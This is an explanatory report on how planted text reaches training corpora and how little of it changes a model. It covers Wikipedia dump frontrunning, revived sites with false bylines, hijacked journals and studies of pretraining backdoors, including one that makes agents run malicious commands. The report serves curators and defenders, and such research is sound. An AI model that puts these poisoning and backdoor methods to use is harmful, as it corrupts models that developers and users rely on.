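Carlini and colleagues repeated the estimate for 35 of the 39 other languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset of Wikipedia text that developers often use for multilingual models. The results ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of the 35 languages, Wikipedia was easier to poison than in English.

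The paper attributes the greater exposure of small editions mainly to the predictability of their dumps, rather than to a shortage of volunteers to revert bad edits. A small edition takes less time to copy, which leaves less room for error in predicting when the process will reach an article. It also changes less from one dump to the next, so the copying speed stays steady. Some larger editions, such as the Spanish and Italian ones, had rates close to the English one.

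The lowest figures may be artefacts of the method. Where people edit rarely, the records narrow the copying times only to wide intervals, so the conservative formula gives a very small number. A low estimate for a small edition is weak evidence that it is safe. Carlini and colleagues do not expect anyone to reach the high figures either, because these editions have the same blocks and editing limits as the English one. But a successful edit could matter more in these languages, since their datasets tend to rely more on Wikipedia. Multilingual BERT, for example, was trained only on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

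### Random order and delay

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how Wikimedia makes its dumps. With either change, a bad edit would have to survive longer to be included in a dump.

One defence is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker would then know only that an article will be copied at some point during the run. If the run takes *T* hours and an edit stays up for *Δ* hours, the chance that the snapshot captures the edit is about *Δ*/*T*. With a run of 24 hours and an average revert time of 2.5 hours, this would protect 1 − 2.5/24, or nearly 90%, of articles.

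That is probably too optimistic, because the average of 2.5 hours does not fit the paper's other figures. If a tenth of reverts take more than a day, those alone bring the average to at least 2.4 hours. Another 22% take between an hour and a day, which raises it above 2.6. Even if every edit that lasts longer than a day is counted as 24 hours, the average could be between 2.6 and 7.8 hours, which would put the protected share between 89% and 67%.

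The calculation leaves about 10% of articles exposed with the defence in place, more than the 6.5% that the researchers estimated without it, because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate and the 10% is not. A fairer figure for the undefended case is the 32% of edits that last more than an hour, which suggests that random order would cut the attacker's chances to a third at best. It would help less against an attacker who used several accounts to restore the edit after each revert.

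The other proposal is for Wikimedia to copy the articles, hold the copy for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make during that day before releasing it. The corrections have to come from trusted people because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text from the copy. Lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%.

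Delay looks like the better defence. It works even if the attacker knows exactly when the copying happens, and a one-day delay hardly matters to developers who may use the dump for months. But it depends on somebody noticing the edit within the day, so articles that few people watch would remain exposed, as would any article where the change looks reasonable to a human editor.

### How Wikimedia makes its exports in 2026

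Carlini and colleagues told researchers at Wikimedia about the problem before publishing, and the researchers acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since built a new export system, but for other reasons. On Phabricator, the public site where its engineers track their work, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* lists the aims as guaranteeing levels of service and retiring the old process.

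In January 2026, the foundation decided to publish the new exports beside the old dumps and to produce both once a month, dropping the mid-month run. The engineers recorded the decision in *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). On its download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*, the foundation now tells users to prefer the new files. The old system still produces a file of current articles without their discussion pages, which many existing tools read, and the engineers said they had no plan to remove it.

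As the engineers planned the new system in *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, every change to a page enters a stream of events, one program stores the changes in large tables, and another writes the export from those tables. The system therefore does not work through the live articles one by one. In August 2025, the tables held about 7.4 billion revisions from all of Wikimedia's sites. According to a measurement in *Update MediaWiki Content History SLO draft for SRE review*, more than 99.6% of one day's changes had reached the tables within 24 hours.

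Wikimedia also regularly checks for revisions that are missing from the tables or differ from its main databases, as its engineers explain on Wikimedia Phabricator. This catches technical faults, but not malicious edits that the tables have recorded correctly.

The weakness probably remains. The new export runs on a fixed date each month, under the schedule in *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, and Wikimedia's published plans include neither a random order nor a waiting period for moderators. Dropping the mid-month run halves the yearly opportunities, but an edit that gets in now stays in the latest version for longer. The 2022 figures may no longer apply to either system, since Wikimedia has also moved the old process to new infrastructure. Nobody appears to have measured how predictable the exports are now.

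### What a curator can check

Curators can protect themselves without any change by Wikimedia. The full-history export contains every revision of every page, with its time and editor. Free tools such as the Community Data Science Collective's *mediawiki_dump_tools* convert it into a table that shows which revisions were reverted. If an edit was made just before an export, its revert won't be in that file, so curators have to check a later month's history. That history will often be available, because developers usually train on a dump well after its release. Curators can then replace any version that editors rejected with one that lasted.

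The curator could also use a cruder check that needs no later data, replacing every article that changed in the last day or two before the export with its last version from before then. At 7 million edits a month, people change fewer than 230,000 pages on an average day, so nearly all articles would stay the same and the rest would be slightly out of date. The effect is much the same as when Wikimedia holds back the dump, except that the curator also loses good edits from those days.

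Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, supplies some of the necessary labels with the text. It says each article record in its HTML dumps includes the revision and the time of the last change. In April 2026, it also added a revert-risk score to its records from Wikidata, Wikimedia's shared database of facts. Such scores could help curators decide which recent changes to inspect, though a carefully written falsehood might well be scored as low risk.

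### Wikipedia's name, but no choice of author or date

A successful edit gives the attacker's text an accurate but misleading source label. The text was on Wikipedia when the dump was made, but nobody else had checked it yet, and readers trust Wikipedia partly because of such checks. A model trained by Gao and colleagues' method would learn the text as typical of Wikipedia.

The attacker has much less control over the other labels. Wikipedia articles have no bylines, only the platform's record of the account behind each edit. An attacker cannot sign an edit as an established editor without taking over that person's account. They could credit an invented quotation to a real person, but the false statement would be in the article's text, and the author label would still show the attacker's account.

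A vandal cannot backdate a Wikipedia edit either, so a curator who wants text from before chatbots became common can take article versions from 2021 or earlier and rely on their dates, which is seldom possible with an ordinary web page. The timing of a frontrunning edit is also a clue, because the edit must be made shortly before the snapshot.

### Edits that stay

An edit that nobody reverts needs no special timing, because it will be in every dump until someone changes it. Neither random order nor a day's delay will keep it out. The defence against such edits is the community of editors. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* cites research that found Wikipedia's self-governance crucial against organised disinformation. The paper itself studies a copy of the Russian Wikipedia that changed outside that community's control. A propagandist can avoid the editors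 by building a separate encyclopedia, as one Russian agency has planned to do, but its articles would not carry Wikipedia's address.

A sustained campaign on Wikipedia has to make edits that other users will accept. This rules out most crude falsehoods, but not selective facts, slanted wording or a steady supply of material from one side. Each edit may comply with the rules, and it can be hard to tell an organised campaign from volunteers who share an interest.

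A 2026 dispute over Wikimedia Commons, the library of images, audio and video that Wikipedia draws on, shows the difficulty. The Polish Press Agency reported it in the Science in Poland article *Expert warns Russian content on Wikimedia Commons could influence AI*. Mariusz Żabiński, who heads a Polish institute and sits on a foreign ministry council on disinformation, said Russia was using Commons to spread propaganda to AI systems. He searched Commons for "annexation of Crimea" and found that more than 40 of the 51 results came from the Russian president's website or a Russian broadcaster in Sevastopol, including recordings of rallies in favour of the annexation.

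Wikimedia Polska, the Polish association of Wikimedia's supporters, rejected the claim that there was a coordinated campaign. It had consulted volunteers on Commons and found no grounds to claim documented Russian interference. It attributed the uploads to copyright rules, because Commons accepts only freely licensed files and the Russian president's website releases some of its material under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. One volunteer said that Commons users upload such material wherever it comes from.

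The search results are consistent with both explanations. Telling them apart would require checking who uploaded the files and whether the uploaders acted together, and Commons keeps the records needed for that. A single search also can't show how one-sided the collection is on other subjects. Even if licensing explains the imbalance, it isn't harmless, because a government that gives its photographs away can fill a free library with its own view of events without uploading anything itself.

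Żabiński did not show that any model had learned from these files. The Wikimedia Foundation has reported a 50% rise since 2024 in the bandwidth used to download media from Commons, mostly because of automated programs that collect images for AI. This does not establish which files ended up in a training corpus or what effect they had.

The source labels in this case appear to be accurate, since anyone can see that a photograph comes from the Russian president's website. Żabiński was more concerned about the files' short descriptions, because they can influence how a person or a model interprets a picture. Unlike the buyer of a lapsed domain, an uploader to Commons supplies both the picture and its description. Other users can correct the description, as they can an article, but only if they notice the slant and agree that it is one.

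## 2024 to 2026: Defunct and imitated publications with false bylines

A site's owner can put any name or date on its pages, unlike a contributor to Wikipedia. Journalists and investigators have found several sites where the publication, its authors and its text were all false, and some genuine outlets that used invented bylines. Most of the people responsible wanted advertising money, publication fees or political influence. Only one, a researcher running a test, had language models in mind. None of the investigations looked for the text in a training corpus, so they show only what a crawler could have collected.

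### An Apple blog under its old writers' names

The Unofficial Apple Weblog, or TUAW, covered Apple's products from 2004 until AOL closed it in 2015. It began publishing again in July 2024. Yahoo had sold the domain that year to Web Orange Limited, according to Engadget's *Apple blog TUAW returns as an AI content farm* (2024). MacRumors' *Apple Blog TUAW Returns With Stolen Graphics and AI-Generated Content* (2024) reported that the buyer was an advertising agency in Hong Kong. The publication had a stake in the story because the new site was using AI to reword MacRumors articles, among others.

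The articles appeared under the names of people who had left the blog long before. One of them, Christina Warren, who last wrote for it in 2009, found her name there and posted about it on Threads. 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog Is Now Publishing AI Articles* describes dozens of former writers listed on the site, each with an AI-generated photograph.

The sale did not include the blog's old articles. According to the new owner's "about" page, its team had rewritten them from copies in the Internet Archive. The rewritten posts had more false labels than the new ones. Warren told Engadget that posts under her name went back to 2004, though she only joined in 2007. A page on the blog's original domain could therefore combine a 2004 date, a real journalist's name and text generated in 2024. A curator who relied on the dates shown on pages to find writing from before chatbots would have accepted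 such a page.

Warren and AppleInsider both thought the scheme was meant to attract visitors from search engines. After Engadget's story appeared, the site replaced many of the former writers' names with generic ones, and "Christina Warren" became "Mary Brown".

The content was mostly reworded Apple news, so a model trained on it would probably have learned few false facts about Apple, but it would have learned to credit articles to the wrong people. Removing duplicates would not reliably help, since a filter that catches copies with a different header or footer can easily miss a reworded article. Checking the domain's registration date would probably have failed too, because a domain normally keeps its original date when its owner sells it.

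### A closed newspaper in Oregon

In January 2023, Rosebud Media closed the *Ashland Daily Tidings*, a local newspaper founded in 1876, and its web domain went inactive. Almost immediately, a *Daily Tidings* website reappeared with eight listed contributors. Van Wing (2024) noted in *Southern Oregon newspaper taken over by AI* that none of them was a reporter working in the area.

Ryan Haas, an editor at the public broadcaster OPB, tried to trace all eight. InvestigateWest's *AI slop is already invading Oregon's local journalism* reproduces his findings. Two of the names belonged to correspondents for the London *Daily Mail*, and two to people who had worked as journalists in southern Oregon. Another belonged to Joe Minihane, a British writer who had been to Oregon once, on holiday in Portland. Ten stories carried his byline in his supposed first month, and reporting them would have required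 more than 1,200 miles of travel. Three of the journalists replied to OPB, and none of them had known that the site was using their names or pictures.

Much of the text came from other newsrooms. Reporters at Ashland News, a local news site now run by former *Daily Tidings* editor Bert Etling, recognised their own stories on the revived site, with new headlines and altered sentences but much the same reporting and quotations. OPB's staff found their work there too.

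The site also falsely claimed that Difference Media, a Texas company founded to promote Christian music, had bought the paper in 2021. Rosebud Media still owned the *Daily Tidings* that year, and a Difference Media official told OPB that the company owned no newspapers. The site's real operators remain unknown. Rosebud's lawyers thought the operators were outside the United States, probably in China, but Rosebud's owner decided against paying to find them.

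The site almost certainly existed to make money from advertising. Google removed its advertisements from pages it judged to break its rules, but the home page still carried some on 2 December 2024. The following month, Chávez and Haas (2025), in *The case of the zombie newspaper in Southern Oregon*, reported that new articles were still appearing almost every day.

Nobody has shown that any of these articles entered a training corpus. But a site funded by advertising needs search engines to find it, so its operators had little reason to block crawlers. That makes the *Daily Tidings* and TUAW more likely sources of training text than a propaganda site hidden from most visitors.

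Minihane's own website suggests how hard it would be to check such a byline automatically. He let its domain lapse in March 2024, and whoever took it over filled it with praise for his journalism and essay writing, along with links offering to sell essays to school students. A program that looked up the *Daily Tidings* reporter there would have found a page, written by another impostor, describing him as an excellent journalist.

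### Copies of working newspapers

The Doppelganger campaign copied news outlets that were still publishing. The German news site T-Online first exposed part of it, and Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) at EU DisinfoLab then named it in *Doppelganger*. They found more than 50 domains imitating 17 outlets, including *Bild*, *The Guardian* and the Italian news agency Ansa, and traces of about 80 false articles, videos and polls from May to September 2022. The content attacked Ukraine and the sanctions on Russia. Many clues pointed to people in Russia, but the investigators could not prove who was responsible.

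The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), written by an FBI agent, named three Russian organisations, Social Design Agency, Structura and ANO Dialog. The agent concluded that they worked under the direction of Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior official in the Russian president's administration. The FBI had obtained the Social Design Agency's internal documents, including invoices for translating articles whose titles matched those of articles on the copied sites. The organisations aimed to weaken support for Ukraine and influence voters in the United States and elsewhere.

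One copy imitated *The Washington Post* at an address that differed from the real one only in its ending. It had the newspaper's layout and logo, and its menus linked to the real site. *Doppelganger* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reproduces false articles under the name of Loveday Morris, a real *Post* reporter. A copy of Fox News used the name of the Fox reporter Rebecca Rosenberg in the same way. The FBI searched the newspaper's real site for the false *Post* articles and found nothing like them.

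The address recorded by the crawler would have identified each copy as fake, but an extractor might have replaced it with the real newspaper's address. When a page specifies its own address, the extractor Trafilatura uses that one instead. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, found that the copies used the same source code as the originals. If that code still specified the newspaper's address, Trafilatura would have labelled a Russian propaganda article as coming from *The Washington Post*, with a *Post* reporter as its author. Nobody appears to have tested this on the archived copies.

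Crawlers probably reached few of these pages. The bare domain showed a blank page or an error, and an article opened only at its full address. Search engines generally did not index the copies. The operators spread the full addresses through advertisements and fake accounts on social media. Alaphilippe and colleagues also found that some German articles were replaced by the Brothers Grimm fairy tale "Old Sultan" when opened outside Germany, so a crawler running from another country would have stored the fairy tale.

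The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, did save some copies, though, and the FBI read the false *Post* articles there. Common Crawl is a separate archive, so it may not hold them, and nobody has reported finding them in a training corpus.

The campaign also ran sites under invented names, and these would have been easier to crawl. Holy Land Herald, written for Jewish Americans, and Cropmarket Chronicles, supposedly about farming in Texas, had ordinary home pages and menus. According to the affidavit, the same articles appeared on the sites with invented names and on the campaign's copies of newspapers. A crawler could have collected the propaganda without the stolen byline or the newspaper's name. EU DisinfoLab says that Portal Kombat, better known as the Pravda network, redistributed similar content.

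In September 2024 the US government seized 32 domains used in the Doppelganger campaign. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) reported that other sites from the campaign were still running a month later.

### Journals with new owners

Fraudulent publishers hijack academic journals by copying a journal's title and its ISSN, the number that identifies a periodical, and then charging researchers to publish papers without peer review. Anna Abalkina, who studies academic fraud at Freie Universität Berlin, keeps a public list of hijacked journals. She told Retraction Watch, a news site about flawed research, that the list had passed 400 entries and was growing by 70 to 80 a year. She estimated that some hijacked journals could earn more than $1 million within several months.

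Some hijackers build a website for a journal that exists only in print, so that theirs is the only one people find online. Others register a journal's own domain after it lapses. The *Russian Law Journal* stopped publishing in 2021, its domain lapsed at the end of 2022, and an imitation of the journal was running there by January 2023 (Abalkina, 2023, *Three journals' web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions*). Web of Science, an index that universities use to judge research, listed 59 papers from the journal for 2022 and 2023. Abalkina concluded that all 59 could have come from the hijackers.

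The byline on most of these papers is probably accurate, because a real person submitted the work and paid to publish it. The journal's title is false, and so is the peer review it implies. Abalkina explains in *Journal hijacking* that some hijackers make a new site look established by filling its archive with papers copied from other hijacked journals or generated by AI. The dates on these archived papers are false, and the bylines may be too. Their full text is often behind a paywall, probably because it does not exist, so a crawler would collect only the titles and names.

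Hijackers have also got into the indexes of trusted journals that a curator might rely on. Abalkina identified 67 hijacked journals that had affected Scopus, another large index, since 2013. Scopus listed unauthorised papers from 33 of them, gave a hijacker's link as the home page of 23 others, and did both for the remaining 11. A curator who followed Scopus's links to collect research would have reached some of the fraudulent sites.

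Abalkina found 383 papers from three hijacked journals in the World Health Organization's database of COVID-19 research, according to Editage's *How to spot a hijacked journal*. One of the three was a linguistics journal that had published on COVID-19 and anaemia in pregnancy. The people who built the database were deliberately selecting medical literature and still included the papers. The database is not a training corpus, but Olmo 3's curators also used academic PDFs, so the same mistake could affect a language model. No one has reported searching a training corpus for hijacked journals.

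### The freelancer "Margaux Blanchard"

False bylines can also appear in genuine publications. *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, August 2025) reported that both outlets had withdrawn features by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard. Tobitt's investigation for Press Gazette, a British trade publication, found the byline in at least six outlets. Mumbrella's *The case of Margaux Blanchard* lists them, including SFGate in California and Index on Censorship, a British organisation that campaigns for free expression. Every article relied on people nobody could trace.

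An editor started the investigation after receiving one of Blanchard's proposals, about Gravemont, supposedly a disused mining town in Colorado. According to The Mill, a Manchester news outlet, he looked for the town and found that it did not exist. *Wired* had already become suspicious because Blanchard asked for payment by an unusual method, and in May it had removed her article about couples who married inside online games. Tobitt reported in *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'* that the magazine later admitted the piece had not gone through a proper fact-check.

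Nobody has established who wrote the articles. Freelance fees are the most likely motive. MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles* reported that it was still unclear whether Blanchard was a real person. If she was not, the author label was false, but the site label was accurate and the date probably was too. Like a planted Wikipedia edit, the text appeared under a trusted site's name before anybody had properly checked it. It was likely to last longer, though, because nobody patrols a magazine's new articles the way Wikipedia's volunteers patrol recent changes.

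A crawler that visited between publication and removal would have stored the articles as genuine *Wired* or *Business Insider* journalism. None of the reports shows that this happened, or that the text was used to train a model.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania to teach students where language models get their information. She explained her reasoning in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She expected credible-looking text on the open web to end up in language models because developers build them largely on Common Crawl. She thought universities and individual researchers were the most credible sources, so she invented a university and a researcher.

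In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). One of the preprints was *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), whose lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser". Its abstract describes an ordinary-looking trial in which half of the fifty participants sat in blue light for twelve hours a day. Further down, *Bixonimania* states that the whole paper is made up, and its acknowledgements thank colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise.

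According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition. At least one peer-reviewed article also cited the work as if the condition were real.

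Osmanovic Thunström presented this as a demonstration of how training data works, but retrieval is a much better explanation, particularly for Copilot, which was part of Microsoft's search engine. She herself acknowledged that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time. The preprint server posted *Bixonimania* on 6 May 2024, so that preprint cannot explain answers from April. The blog posts or the other preprint might, but only weeks had passed, and developers normally take months to turn newly crawled text into a finished model. Some of the questions also mentioned bixonimania by name, and a chatbot may go along with an unfamiliar term without having read about it anywhere.

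Searching training data for "bixonimania" could still answer the question the experiment was designed for. She made up the word, so any appearance of it in a corpus from 2024 would almost certainly trace back to her team. Olmo 3's web text is recent enough and anyone could search it, but no such search appears to have been published. Questioning newer chatbots would be less useful, because the press covered the hoax widely in 2026 and a model may have learned about the disease from articles that call it fake.

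The authors, university and city named in the preprint's text were all false. The server's own record correctly showed where the text was hosted and when it was submitted and posted. But hosting on a preprint server does not guarantee that a text is reliable, and Osmanovic Thunström had expected some filter to treat preprints with more caution.

### What a curator could have noticed

TUAW's gap in publication would have been the easiest to find in crawl records. The blog closed in 2015, and new articles appeared on its domain nine years later. Common Crawl also has archives from before 2015, so a curator could look for the original of any post dated 2004 and compare the wording. The gap at the *Daily Tidings* was far shorter, and a crawler that misses much of the web each month might not have recorded it.

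A change of ownership is a weak sign that a publication is not genuine, because real newspapers often change hands. Rosebud Media bought the *Daily Tidings* in 2017, and the paper that replaced its sister title was sold to a Mississippi company in 2024. A curator who dropped every publication with a new owner would lose a lot of real local news. Checking the new owner's account against other records is more precise. According to the *Daily Tidings* site, the paper was sold in 2021, two years before the previous owner closed it.

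Both revived sites changed the bylines on existing pages after reporters started asking questions. Genuine publications rarely change the bylines on many old articles at once, and comparing two crawls of the same pages would reveal the change. A pipeline like Olmo 3's would tend to destroy that evidence because it keeps only the most recently collected of several near-identical copies. The remaining copy would credit "Mary Brown" and contain nothing linking that name to Christina Warren.

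A simpler check for copied newspapers is to compare the name a page displays with the address in the crawl record. For journals, Abalkina recommends looking up the publisher in the ISSN Portal or in Crossref, which registers the DOI numbers that identify papers. Real DOIs start with 10, but some hijackers use fake ones that may start with 12, 16 or 20. Her list of hijacked journals includes sites that have since disappeared, so it is useful for cleaning old crawls as well as new ones.

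None of these checks would have caught Margaux Blanchard or bixonimania, because *Wired* and the preprint server were what they appeared to be. A curator could fetch each page again before finishing a corpus and drop anything its publisher had withdrawn. That would have removed the *Wired* article once the magazine withdrew it. The preprint server did not withdraw *Bixonimania* until 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it, so a curator working in 2024 would have found no notice. The only warning then was in the paper itself, and a classifier that scores writing quality could easily have missed it.

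## 2024 to 2025: How much planted text it takes to change a model

A revived newspaper might add a few thousand articles to a training corpus, while a Wikipedia edit changes only one. Whether so little text can affect a model depends on how the amount needed grows with the corpus. If an attacker had to supply 0.1% of the tokens, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would require 10 billion, or about six million articles of 1,250 words each. Few outsiders could plant that much, and the task would get harder as corpora grew. But if a fixed number of documents is enough whatever the size of the corpus, a larger corpus offers no protection. It may even help the attacker, because it draws on more pages that outsiders can write.

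### A share of the corpus

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count roughly measures its size). Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then put the models through post-training, in which developers use examples of good answers to turn a model into a helpful and safe chatbot.

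The researchers tried four attacks. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish, repeat the text it had been given (which could expose a company's private instructions), or comply with harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger phrase and aimed to make the model prefer one product to another, or get a factual comparison wrong, for anyone who asked.

All the attacks except the harmful-requests backdoor persisted through post-training. Safety training overwrote that backdoor, although the trigger still often made the model's answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspected their models had not trained long enough to learn such a complicated behaviour.

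The researchers tested lower shares of planted text only for the gibberish attack, which still clearly worked at 0.001%. That figure became well known, but it doesn't show how much text the other attacks need.

Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of a training corpus. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could plant text in 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the corpus Zhang and colleagues sampled from. Planting that much would have poisoned almost 0.3% of the corpus. The argument is much weaker for a corpus like Olmo 3's, which contains far less Wikipedia text.

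A more relevant limitation of the experiments is that every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant one million poisoned tokens. The results could not show whether the attack worked because of the share of poisoned tokens or their absolute number.

### Medical misinformation

In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues at New York University tested false claims instead of trigger phrases. They put AI-written medical misinformation into copies of the Pile, the open corpus from 2020. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of these fields. The resulting models repeated more misinformation about the chosen topics and gave more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

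The researchers then lowered the amount of planted text. In their vaccine test, 2,000 false articles replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, and harmful content increased by 4.8%, according to the result quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers at this level contained incorrect information. The poisoning caused most of these errors if the 4.8% is in percentage points, but it added well under one percentage point if the 4.8% is a relative increase.

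The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, so Tangermann exaggerates when he writes that a model poisoned at this level "falls apart". A developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning. Neither changing the prompts nor giving the models further instruction training repaired them.

As a defence, the researchers built a program that compares medical statements in a model's answers with a database of established relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, according to NYU Langone, the university's medical centre. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the program's precision as 81.3%, so nearly a fifth of its warnings were false alarms.

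Alber and colleagues also estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. They scaled up from 2,000 articles because Llama 2's corpus is twenty times larger. The estimate assumes that an attacker must plant a fixed share of the training data. If the absolute number of articles matters instead, 2,000 might still be enough.

### 250 documents in every corpus

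Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption for backdoors. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

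The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas many other behaviours appear only after further training. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. Loosely, a perplexity of 100 means the average token had a probability of about 1%. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50, the increase at which the text was noticeably worse.

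With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed everywhere.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if every model had required that same share.

| Parameters | Tokens in the corpus | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed at a fixed 0.0035% |
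|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Changing the smallest model took more than 100 planted documents, though possibly fewer than 250. If the number needed were a fixed share of the training data, the largest model would have required over 2,000, which is hard to reconcile with the result.

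The number of poisoned documents needed was only roughly constant. The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts showing when each model began to produce gibberish. The two largest did so after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after roughly 150 to 250. Larger models generally learn more from each example, which could offset any weakening by the extra clean text they train on. But the smallest model changed after about the same number of poisoned documents whether it trained on half or twice the usual amount of clean text, so the amount of clean text made little difference by itself, at least over that fourfold range.

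Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, although the model needed more of them when many appeared in the same training step.

The earlier results from Zhang and colleagues also fit the idea that an attack needs a fixed amount of poisoned text. Their gibberish attack worked clearly with one million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 168,000 tokens and worked with 420,000. The two teams used different documents and measured success at different stages, so the agreement is only approximate.

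These results don't show that 250 documents would work on the largest commercial models. The largest corpus in the study had 260 billion tokens, while developers now use trillions. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents would make up about 0.000004%, roughly one-fortieth of the lowest share at which the attack succeeded.

### When clean text strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean text strengthened the effect of poisoned text instead of diluting it. They studied fine-tuning, in which a developer gives a finished model a small amount of further training.

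In one experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, in response to requests that included a certain first name. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. They fine-tuned another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, written in response to requests without that name. This copy answered in German for 72% of prompts that included the name and for none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

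Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so these lists alone cannot show which of them goes with German. The ordinary lists contain the task without German, which makes the name the more likely cause. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

Poisoned examples made up almost 5% of the larger mixture, far more than in the pretraining studies, so the result doesn't predict what happens in a web corpus. But it does mean that a curator who tests a suspicious batch of text by training a small model on it alone, before adding it to the corpus, could miss a backdoor. Testing the batch together with similar clean text would be safer.

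### A backdoor that acts

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more complicated behaviour in agents, which are models that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent run a malicious command.

In this case, 250 documents had no effect on models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4% of the test prompts that contained the trigger, even with 32 attempts at each.

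Comparing document counts exaggerates the difference from the gibberish backdoor. These documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. With a similar amount of text, the gibberish backdoor worked at every model size, while Hu and colleagues' attack barely worked. Their attack targeted a harder behaviour, which probably explains much of the gap, but they also measured their result after post-training, which Souly and colleagues did not test.

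The attack was much stronger when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents. When the trigger was an ordinary detail in the user's request, the largest model ran the command in about half of all attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was an unusual string in material the agent had to read, it ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 10.5% of prompts. Three stages of clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and the models performed normally on ordinary tasks.

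These experiments do not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for such behaviours. The runs with less poison used one model per setting, and their results were erratic. With 50,000 documents and the unusual trigger, the success rate was 20.8% for the middle-sized model but 0.8% for the largest. Even at 0.1%, repeated runs could differ by more than fifty percentage points.

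Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, restricting what the agent can do and asking a person to approve risky actions. These defences work even if the developer never finds the poisoned text.

### Beliefs, character and overall quality

A trigger phrase in these studies was usually rare or absent in the clean text, so the model didn't learn a different response to it from the rest of the corpus. But many accurate pages contradict a false claim about vaccines, and a larger corpus will probably contain more of them, which is a reason to doubt that the constant number applies to beliefs. It might still apply to beliefs about obscure subjects. An invented disease like bixonimania has no accurate literature to contradict it, at least until journalists report the hoax.

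The existing experiments on beliefs can't show whether the effect depends on the number of planted documents or on their share of the corpus, because neither Zhang and colleagues nor Alber and colleagues varied the size of the corpus independently of the number of planted documents. Graf and colleagues shifted models' preferences between companies with comment-style text that made up 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens, though later instruction training removed most of the effect in their larger models.

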